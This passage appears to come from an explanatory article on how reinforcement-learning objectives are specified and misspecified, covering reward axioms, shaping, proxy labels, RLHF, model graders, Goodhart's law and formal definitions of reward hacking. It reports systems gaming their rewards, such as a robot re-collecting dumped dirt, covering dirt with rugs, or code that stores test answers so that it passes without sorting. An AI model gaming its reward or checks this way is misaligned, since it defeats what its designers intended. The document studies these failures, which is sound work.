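Some ordinary goals have the same structure. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the designer cares enough about a predictable total, the agent should always choose the reward it didn't get the first time, so that the total is always 1. The right choice depends on the first reward, and here too the remedy is to record that reward in the state.

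### Goals that break the older axioms

Adding memory does not help with goals that violate the four original axioms, and some of these goals are common. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest trips it can get while using at most 10 units of energy per trip on average. Route X takes 20 minutes and uses 10 units. Route Y takes 15 minutes but uses 11, which is over the limit, so the company prefers X. Now suppose half of all trips go by a third route that uses 9 units. If the other half go by Y, the average is 10, which is within the limit. The company therefore prefers Y to X for those trips, and this reversal violates the independence axiom.

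Bowling and colleagues use an abstract example of this kind to show that goals with a limit on an average do not always fit their definition of goals and purposes. Companies set budgets all the time, so this seems a better reason to doubt the hypothesis than to deny that a budget is a goal. The company could put a price on energy instead, but that would be a somewhat different goal.

Absolute priorities violate continuity, so a reward function cannot express them. Suppose the cleaning robot can collect 4 grams of dirt safely, or 5 grams with a small chance of injuring the cat. If the designer scores each gram at 1 and an injury at minus a million, the robot will take any risk below about one in a million for the extra gram. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero.

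In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) call an outcome infinitely bad if even the smallest chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. They prove that a designer who considers some outcome infinitely bad, but whose preferences otherwise satisfy the usual axioms, needs a reward made of two numbers. The agent compares policies first on the number that represents safety and uses the other only to break ties.

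Few people would want this in their homes, because if every trip out of the dock added a tiny risk to the cat, the robot would never clean. Also, if the designer knows every risk the robot could face, a single large enough penalty leads to the same best policy. The result matters most when the risks are unknown and the designer would give up everything else to reduce them.

Completeness can also fail, since a person may be unable to rank justice against mercy and yet not be indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to leave out goals with incomparable values, and recommends staying open to other ways of describing goals. Abel and Ho list eleven ways to describe goals, including Markov reward, and rate eight as more expressive than Markov reward. They attribute the appeal of Markov rewards largely to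 convenience, since many planning and learning algorithms depend on them.

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This is a different claim from the reward hypothesis. On this view, almost any reward would be enough to produce these abilities if the environment is rich enough. An agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, and eventually build a corporation.

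*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies to Silver and colleagues by comparing their pebble-collecting agent to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent system, told to make paperclips, enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. Even if Silver and colleagues are right about where intelligence comes from, their agent would still be a disaster for people who value other things.

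Vamplew and colleagues' main objection is that a single number hides trade-offs. One reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, as Silver and colleagues had written, but maximizing a weighted sum never selects some reasonable compromises. Suppose the cleaning robot can clean ten rooms upstairs, ten downstairs, or four on each floor, because it loses time on the stairs. If each floor has a weight of one half, either one-sided plan scores 5 and the balanced plan scores 4. If the weights are unequal but still sum to one, one of the one-sided plans scores more than 5 and the balanced plan still scores 4. A household that wants both floors reasonably clean every day therefore cannot get the balanced plan by adjusting the weights.

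The smaller of the two room counts is also a single number, and it favors the balanced plan, scoring it 4 and the others 0. But that number isn't known until the end of the run, so the reward again needs a memory of what the robot has done. The example therefore counts against weighted sums, not single numbers in general. Vamplew and colleagues also cite absolute priorities, which support their case better.

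Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that Markov rewards made of several numbers can characterise any set of deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. The parcel task needs two numbers, one rewarding parcels on the left and the other parcels on the right. A policy is acceptable if both totals are above zero.

An agent with several rewards still has to choose one action, so someone has to decide how to trade the rewards off against each other. Vamplew and colleagues accept this and propose that a system learn good policies for many possible trade-offs, so that an overseer can select one, review the results and change the selection without starting again. They argue that such a system could also explain a bad decision by showing which objective it sacrificed for another. These are good practical reasons to keep the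 rewards separate, even when a single number could express the goal.

### Writing an expressible goal correctly

Vamplew and colleagues also distinguish between whether a reward exists and whether someone can design it. Even if everything a squirrel does maximises a single reward called survival, this does not help an engineer write that reward down. Abel and colleagues and Bowling and colleagues both give efficient algorithms for constructing a Markov reward where one exists, but these algorithms need an exact statement of the task or of the designer's preferences. Without such a statement, a designer can still write the wrong reward for a goal that satisfies all five axioms. The robot vacuum that tips out its bin to collect the same dirt twice is an example, since its designer could have subtracted a point for every gram it dropped. Adding memory or a second number can make an inexpressible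 goal expressible, but a reward with both can still reward the wrong thing.

An experiment by Abel and colleagues shows the difference. Their agent moved around a four-by-three grid with a flag in one square and a fire in another, and had a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. The conventional reward is +1 for reaching the flag and −1 for entering the fire. The researchers wanted one of two extremely cautious policies, in which an agent beside the fire steers in a safe direction and waits for a slip to carry it onwards.

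With the conventional reward, the agent learned policies that did not quite match either of these. Abel and colleagues' algorithm did find a Markov reward that expresses the cautious task, and the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy with it. But the algorithm needed both cautious policies as input, with an action for every square, and a designer who can supply those has already written the decision rules.

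## How objectives are written, shaped, learned and checked

Designers who cannot list the right action for every situation can instead train a system to optimise a number that scores its behaviour. They can write a formula for that number, or supply labelled examples, demonstrations or comparisons from which a program works it out. They can also leave the scoring to a checking program or another AI model. The choice affects which mistakes are likely.

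### Rewards written by hand

The most direct method is to write the reward function as a formula or code, and a very simple one can be enough. In the late 1990s Jette Randløv, a doctoral student at the Niels Bohr Institute, helped train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle. The agent received five measurements, including how far the bicycle was leaning, and chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. The reward function only penalized falling over, and nobody gave the agent the steering rule that Polanyi had worked out for human cyclists. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), reports that the agent fell about 500 times on average before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

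Riding to a particular place was harder. Suppose the goal is a kilometre away and the agent gets a reward only when it arrives. An agent that steers at random will almost never arrive, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. Researchers call such a reward sparse. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way as hints.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) at first rewarded their agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

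Suppose the agent earns one point for every metre it moves closer to the goal and loses none for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, half of each lap brings it about 60 metres closer and earns about 60 points, while the other half takes it back without a penalty. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points, but only once, so circling earns more after 17 laps. Adding a bonus for arriving only raises the number of laps needed.

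The obvious repair is to subtract a point for every metre the agent moves away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this idea. The designer chooses a potential function Φ (phi), which gives a number to every state. For the bicycle, it could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Each move from a state s to a state s′ then earns an extra reward, on top of the ordinary one, of

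F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With no discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is simply the rise in potential. If the agent goes from A to B to C and back to A, its extra rewards add up to

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the terms cancel in a loop of any length. The bicycle gains 60 points on one half of its circle and loses them on the other.

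The same cancellation works for routes that are not loops. Over a run of T steps, with discounting, the extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a run can end, whether the bicycle arrives or falls, the first term disappears. The rest depends only on where the run started, which the agent cannot change, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus of any other form can make a worse policy score highest in some environments.

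The theorem allows any potential function, but a good one speeds up learning. Klassen explains that the ideal potential for each state is the highest total reward the agent can still earn from there, which designers have to estimate because they don't know it in advance. In a grid where each step loses a point and about four moves in five succeed, a reasonable estimate is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding these bonuses has the same effect as using the potentials as the learner's initial estimates. The potentials then serve as a first guess that experience can correct, and they don't change the task.

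Later algorithms learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a target without any shaping, but designers still use it for other tasks. The guarantee covers only the added hints, and the original reward can still be wrong. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) used potential-based shaping to train a simulated cleaning robot whose reward counted the squares a sensor registered as clean, and the robot learned to cover dirt with rugs.

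### Labels that stand for something else

In supervised learning, people supply answers instead of a formula. The objective can still be misspecified, because somebody has to decide what counts as the answer. Often the outcome developers care about isn't recorded in any database, so they use something that is.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a case of this in American health care. Hospitals run programs that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Because these programs are expensive, hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The intended objective of the tool in the study was to find health need, but its stated objective was to predict a patient's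 medical costs for the following year. It made this prediction from a year of insurance claims and did not use the patient's race.

The researchers compared the tool's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to unequal access to care. A tool that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

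The researchers tested whether the label was responsible by training three models in the same way on the same data and changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model scored at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
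| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. The study's abstract reports that removing the disparity would raise their share of the automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients using data on their actual health that year, which would not be available in advance. The 26.7% is a better guide to what changing the label can achieve.

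Cost was an understandable choice of label, because the programs exist partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. Human review did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the program, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The mistake was relatively easy to fix because the hospital's records contained a better label. Developers who use arrests to measure crime, or supervisors' ratings to measure good work, may not have a better label available.

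### Demonstrations

People who cannot define or measure a good result may still be able to demonstrate one. In inverse reinforcement learning, they supply demonstrations, and a program searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal or nearly optimal. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a policy on the inferred reward.

Plain imitation copies a person's actions without inferring the reward behind them. Inferring the reward helps when circumstances change. If a person vacuums around a sleeping cat, an imitating robot may learn to follow a curved path across the carpet. A robot that has inferred a penalty for touching the cat can avoid it wherever it lies.

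However, the demonstrations never identify a single reward function. A reward of zero for every action fits any demonstration, because it makes all behaviour equally good. A reward of 1 for exactly the demonstrated moves and 0 for all others also fits, as does the true reward multiplied by two. The theorem about potential functions implies infinitely many more candidates. Potential-based bonuses leave the best policies unchanged, so watching a perfect expert cannot reveal whether the expert's reward includes them.

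*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends that theorem to every change in the reward that preserves the best policies, and works out what other kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward. It argues that this ambiguity is a problem only for some uses. There is no need to identify the right reward if all the remaining candidates lead to the same policy in the place where the robot will work.

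Rewards that fit the same demonstrations can lead to different behaviour in a new situation. Suppose a person vacuums every room except the bedroom, perhaps because a baby is asleep there or because the room is already clean. A reward that penalises entering the bedroom fits this behaviour, and so does one based only on removing dirt. If the bedroom is dirty the next day, a robot would stay out under the first reward but go in under the second. Demonstrations on days when the bedroom is dirty would help to show which reward is right. Developers can also build in assumptions about which rewards are plausible, but then the result depends on their judgement as well as on the demonstrator's.

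The program also has to assume something about what the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, explain that robots interpret a demonstration or correction as a nearly optimal choice from a set of options. This can go wrong if the set is wrong. A robot that assumes its owner could have lifted the sofa may conclude that the owner does not mind the dust underneath. (A related method, inverse reward design, treats even a hand-written reward as evidence of what the designer wants.)

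### Human comparisons

When people say which of two results is better, developers can fit a reward to their choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised for paired comparisons. It assumes that each result has a score r, and that the probability of a person preferring result A to result B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

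If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it is about 73%. With those scores, the loss, calculated as for labelled pictures, is about 0.31 if the person chooses A and about 1.31 if they choose B. Training then adjusts the model to raise the score of the chosen result relative to the other, and the adjustment is stronger when the model gave that choice a lower probability. Adding 5 to both scores would not change the probabilities or losses, so the comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

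For language models, this is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers have used to train ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A typical version has four steps:

1. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on example answers written by people.
2. The model produces several answers to each of many prompts, and people compare or rank them.
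3. Developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score.
4. The first model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the last step, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model that came out of step 1. The number that training maximises is then the average of

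r(answer) − β × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer four times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. The penalty helps to keep the model close to the kind of answers that people have judged.

The people in step 2 may never see the answers that earn the reward in step 4, and their judgements are also imperfect. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a test with ten people who had at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning, on tasks where the researchers knew the true reward. Participants' choices were wrong 12.8% of the time with an ordinary interface for comparing pairs and 10.8% of the time with an interface for comparing groups. Ten people are too few to say much about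 the difference between the interfaces, but both error rates are high for experienced participants.

A chatbot's answers often have no true reward to check against. People may choose an answer because it sounds confident, and the reward model learns that preference too. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a reward model with few errors on the answers people compared can still give bad guidance once training moves on to different answers.

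### Checkers, rubrics and model graders

A reward model only estimates how people would judge an answer. When a computer can test the answer, developers can use the test as the reward instead, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero.

For a mathematics problem, the model must put its final answer in an agreed place. The checker extracts the answer, converts it to a standard form so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal, and compares it with the known answer. It gives a score of 0 to a correct answer in a form it does not recognise, and a score of 1 to a lucky guess. For code, the checker runs the program on chosen inputs. If the task is to sort any list but the tests contain only three lists, a program that stores the three sorted lists will pass without being able to sort.

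Many useful answers have no single correct form. In 2025 and 2026 developers have increasingly used rubrics for these, which are lists of criteria with points attached. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot about chest pain. A physician might give 5 points for urging the person to call an ambulance, 2 for asking whether the pain spreads to the arm, 1 for plain language, and −6 for advising them to wait until morning. A second language model, the grader, reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. An answer that urges an ambulance in plain language but asks nothing earns 6 of the 8 available points, or 0.75. If it also recommends a drug that does not exist, the score is still 0.75, because the physician did not think to list that. (Some graders score each step of the reasoning or apply written principles instead.)

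In robotics, AI models can now write the reward function and grade the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that work this way. A language model receives a description of the task, often with the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions. The system trains a policy on each, keeps the reward that worked best, and returns information about the training to the language model, which writes improved versions. In one run of a system called Eureka, where the task was to press a button with a robot arm, policies trained on the first eight rewards had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

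The system needs another score to choose the best reward. Eureka uses a human-written benchmark score for the task. Other systems use a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, to judge from video frames whether the robot has finished. People then need to supply little more than the task description, and the system selects rewards by how complete the task looks.

This works surprisingly well by the usual measure. The researchers built two systems that were identical except that one used a vision-language grader and the other used the human-written score. Over 21 tasks, the system using the human-written score ranked first among all the systems compared, and the one using the vision-language grader ranked second.

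But that ranking uses benchmark scores, so two authors also watched videos of the trained policies and rated whether each had completed its task. For a robot arm handling objects, their ratings matched the benchmark closely, with a correlation of 0.78 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation was only 0.36 for robots that help patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. Success in those tasks depends on force, speed and other things that are hard to see in a video. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark but at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

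The authors suspect that vision-language models will have the same difficulty as people, and recommend giving them measurements such as speed along with the pictures. The exact correlations are uncertain because there were only two raters, but the explanation that graders cannot penalise a force they cannot observe is convincing.

### How well designers do

Textbooks on AI and on reinforcement learning advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not how they think the system should achieve it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined whether researchers follow this advice by reviewing 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every one they could find from the top conferences and journals in robotics and machine learning. For ten of these, they reconstructed the reward function in detail, mostly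 by writing to the authors, and then applied eight "sanity checks".

The first check is whether a reward function mixes hints with outcomes. At least 13 of the 19 did, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of the lane or penalising it for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the reward functions in detail, including eight of these 13. None of the eight papers separated the hints from the true objective or offered a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping.

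The second check compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nearly everybody would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions for which the researchers could calculate both totals, seven gave the crash the higher score. For example, if a car earns a point per metre and loses 100 points for a collision, a crash after 500 metres leaves it with 400 points, while a parked car has none.

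The third check measures how much risk is acceptable under a reward function. Suppose the trip is one kilometre and the penalty for a collision is 1,500 points. A successful trip now earns 1,000, a crash halfway earns −1,000, and staying parked earns 0. This reward passes the second check. But a policy that crashes on half its trips averages 0, the same as staying parked, so driving scores higher than parking as long as the car covers more than 1.5 kilometres per crash. Raising that threshold to a million kilometres would require a penalty of about a billion points.

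None of the nine reward functions required a car to crash less often than drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US, based on a rough estimate of those drivers' crash rate. Even the strictest allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as that estimate.

These were research projects in simulation, and one was a racing game, so the numbers do not describe cars on public roads. Knox and colleagues also calculated the totals without discounting, though nearly all the papers had used discounting in training. Designers can also have a reason to set low penalties, since an untrained system that loses a billion points per crash may learn never to move. The researchers reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it as the driving improves, so that the final reward reflects the risk the designers accept.

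All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched what it did and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This catches blatant failures, such as driving in circles. But it fits the reward to one training algorithm and one set of test situations, and nobody knows how it will work elsewhere.

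*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied how designing a reward function by trial and error affects the result. Of the 24 experts surveyed, 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. The experiments used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty, and it cannot eat while thirsty. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

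A correct reward for avoiding hunger is easy to write: the agent gets 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for each step with it. But many algorithms learn faster with extra rewards, such as one for not being thirsty. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions, each consisting of four numbers for the four combinations of hunger and thirst. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, the new ranking of the rewards was largely unrelated to the old one, so a reward that worked well in one setting could do badly in another.

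The researchers then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function to train the best agent they could on the same kind of grid. The grid had a few squares, the experts had four numbers to set, and they knew exactly what the goal was. Even so, 68% fitted the reward too closely to their choice of algorithm or settings. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended.

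Booth and colleagues trace many of these mistakes to how people think about rewards. Experts tended to rate how good each situation was, while the algorithm adds up the ratings over time. Suppose an expert gives 1 point for a step without hunger, 0.9 for a step with hunger but no thirst, and 0 for a step with both. These ratings put the situations in the right order, but if food and water are in opposite corners, six moves apart, the best policy under this reward is never to eat. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.8 points per step. An agent that walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back earns at most about 0.7, because it gets nothing on the way back.

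Researchers have since tried to make such mistakes easier to find. A 2024 survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from the eight sanity checks, some of which it called impractical to carry out by hand for driving in traffic. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tests a partial remedy, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, with 11 practitioners. The coefficient measures how well a reward function's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's, which turns the comparison of the crashed and parked cars into a routine test over many pairs. It can only detect problems that show up in the behaviour people have ranked, and it does not remove the temptation to add hints. In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of 11 participants still chose dense rewards,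 which give feedback throughout the task, over sparse ones.

According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, reward functions written by language models typically score far better than human-written ones. But most are weighted sums, and in later rounds the models mainly adjust the weights, much as the driving researchers did.

The human-written benchmarks used to evaluate these systems can also be wrong. On two tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether training had merely produced odd policies, the researchers wrote two simple ones by hand. One hopped while facing backwards, the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained ones.

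## How a stated objective departs from the intended one

The designers of the benchmark for humanoid robots wanted a robot that walked, but the benchmark gave a high score to one that hopped while facing backwards. In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind named three things that can differ in a case like this: the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (what they write down) and the revealed specification (what the system does).

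Rudner and Toner explain the terms with a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is to get the mug to another place within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification might be a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is how the robot behaves in use. If the robot carries a full mug tipped on its side, the fault is in the design specification, because the formula has no term for spilled coffee.

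*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes misspecification as the gap between the ideal specification and the design specification. The design specification includes the training environment and the learning algorithm as well as the reward, because the designer chooses all three. A gap between the design specification and the revealed specification can arise because the system learned badly, or because it competently pursues a wrong goal even though the stated objective was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) treats the second case as a separate problem.

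More training helps only when a system has learned its stated objective badly. Amazon trained a tool to rate job applicants from one to five stars, using the résumés of people it had already hired. The company wanted strong candidates, but the stated objective favoured candidates who resembled past hires, so a better-trained model would have copied the old hiring pattern more closely. According to Rudner and Toner, the tool learned to give lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and engineers discovered this only after several months.

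Nobody can measure this gap directly, because nobody has a formula for what Amazon intended. In a simulation, however, researchers can write both objectives. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave agents a reward function to maximise and judged them by a separate performance function that the agents never saw. An agent with a high reward but a low performance score has met the stated objective without meeting the intended one.

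### Four ways a proxy stops tracking its goal

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once somebody relies on it to control something. People now usually quote Goodhart's law in a simpler form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

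- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest score also means choosing a lucky error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind is stronger than its makers designed it for.
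- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together for some other reason, so raising the proxy directly does not raise the goal. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it better.
- Adversarial: somebody with different goals manipulates the proxy. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

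Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of the four, and it affects every inexact proxy. Suppose a company tests many cleaning policies with an unreliable dirt sensor. The true differences between policies and the sensor's errors both follow a bell curve, with the same spread. A policy that scores 10 grams above average can then be expected to be only 5 grams better than average. The highest-scoring policy is still the best choice the company can make from the scores. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of the list, objects that this does not seem to be what Goodhart's law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. The first objection is fair, since the scores still predict which policies are better and only exaggerate the differences between them.

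Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because a proxy can pass every test under ordinary conditions and then fail abruptly. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger (the tail of the error distribution). A very high score still usually indicates a success if huge errors are much rarer than huge successes, but if huge errors are fairly common, most of the highest scores are errors, and optimising the measure can make the true result worse.

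### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Goodhart's law describes a tendency. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, wanted to know exactly when a better score on a proxy could come with a worse true result. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In symbols, there are two policies π and π′ (pi and pi prime) such that

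J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under the two reward functions. If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

The cleaning robot starts with 10 grams of dirt on the floor and has three possible policies. It can clean once and stop; collect the dirt, tip it out and start again until the battery runs out; or do nothing. Under the second policy, it collects 42 grams in total, tips out 40 and leaves 8 on the floor. The stated objective is the number of grams collected, and the intended one is the number of grams gone from the floor at the end. The last column shows another possible proxy, which gives credit only if the floor is spotless.

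| Policy | Grams collected (stated) | Grams gone from floor (intended) | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean once | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Tip out and collect again | 42 | 2 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grams collected is a hackable proxy for grams gone because the two measures rank the first two policies in opposite orders. If a lock on the bin stopped the robot from tipping it out, only the first and last policies would remain. Both measures rank those two in the same order, so the proxy would be safe.

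The pass mark is unhackable even with all three policies, because it never reverses the intended order, though it fails to distinguish the second policy from the third. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, some proxy differs from the true ranking without contradicting it. In their example, a house has three equally important rooms. Rewarding a robot for cleaning the attic and bedroom is safe even if the reward ignores the kitchen, but rewarding it for the attic alone is not, because the robot would then prefer a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, the details a designer leaves out must not together matter more than any single detail in the proxy.

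But the pass mark is no longer a safe proxy if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans once on 10% of its runs and does nothing on the rest. On average it earns 0.1 pass marks and removes 1 gram. A robot that always tips out what it has collected and collects it again earns no pass marks but removes 2 grams. The random policy therefore scores higher on the proxy but lower on the intended objective.

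The main theorem generalises this to Markov rewards in any environment with finitely many states and actions, provided that the set of possible policies contains an open set. Roughly, this means that the set contains some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. A proxy that ranks the policies in the same order as the true reward is as hard to write as the true reward, and a proxy that scores them all equally is useless for choosing between them.

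The set of all policies that choose actions from the current state alone contains an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that excluding bad policies does not help, because the set of policies that score within a given distance of the best also contains an open set. The same is true of the set of nearly deterministic policies, such as those that take one action at least 99% of the time in each state.

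The reason is that expected reward is linear. A policy's total is the sum, over every action in every state, of the reward for that action times how often the policy takes it there, with later visits counting for less. The total forms a tilted plane when plotted against these frequencies. Unless the planes for two reward functions slope up in exactly the same direction, some direction leads up on one and down on the other. An open set of policies leaves room for a small step in every direction, so some small change in policy raises one total and lowers the other.

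This applies even to narrow tasks. If a designer rewards a robot only for clean floors, hoping not to contradict anything else the household values, that reward is still a proxy for the household's values as a whole, and the theorem implies that the two are hackable.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. A reward is hackable if even one pair of policies is ranked in opposite orders under the stated and intended rewards, even if the difference is tiny and training would never find either policy. The definition also counts cases where the intended reward rises as the stated one falls. If some way of neglecting the dishes happened to solve climate change, a dishwashing reward would be hackable, though a robot would be very unlikely to discover this by accident. Hackability therefore shows that a failure is possible, not how likely it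 is. They advise using learned rewards to find a policy, then testing the policy before anyone relies on it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, such as the system the designers already have. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse, by the true reward, than that reference policy. Suppose the company's old robot removes 5 grams on average, and on its runs, grams collected and grams gone rise and fall together. The policy that maximises grams collected removes only 2, so it counts as reward hacking. If it removed 6, it would not, even though cleaning once removes 10. This definition is closer to what designers want to know, which is whether optimising the proxy leaves them worse off than before. It also makes it possible to prove that some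 rewards are safe from hacking in this sense, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does so, under its assumptions, for the rewards its method repairs.

### What happens to the things an objective omits

If the stated objective ranks two policies in the wrong order, the resulting loss may be 8 grams of dirt or something much worse. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out conditions under which the loss has no limit.

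In one model, a person always prefers more of each of several attributes of the world. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point, getting more of one means giving up some of another. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps raising its score as far as it can.

Their example is a system that ranks posts on a social network. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. To represent users' limited attention, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose diversity and well-being start out high and no attribute can fall below zero:

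| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Stated total | Intended total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
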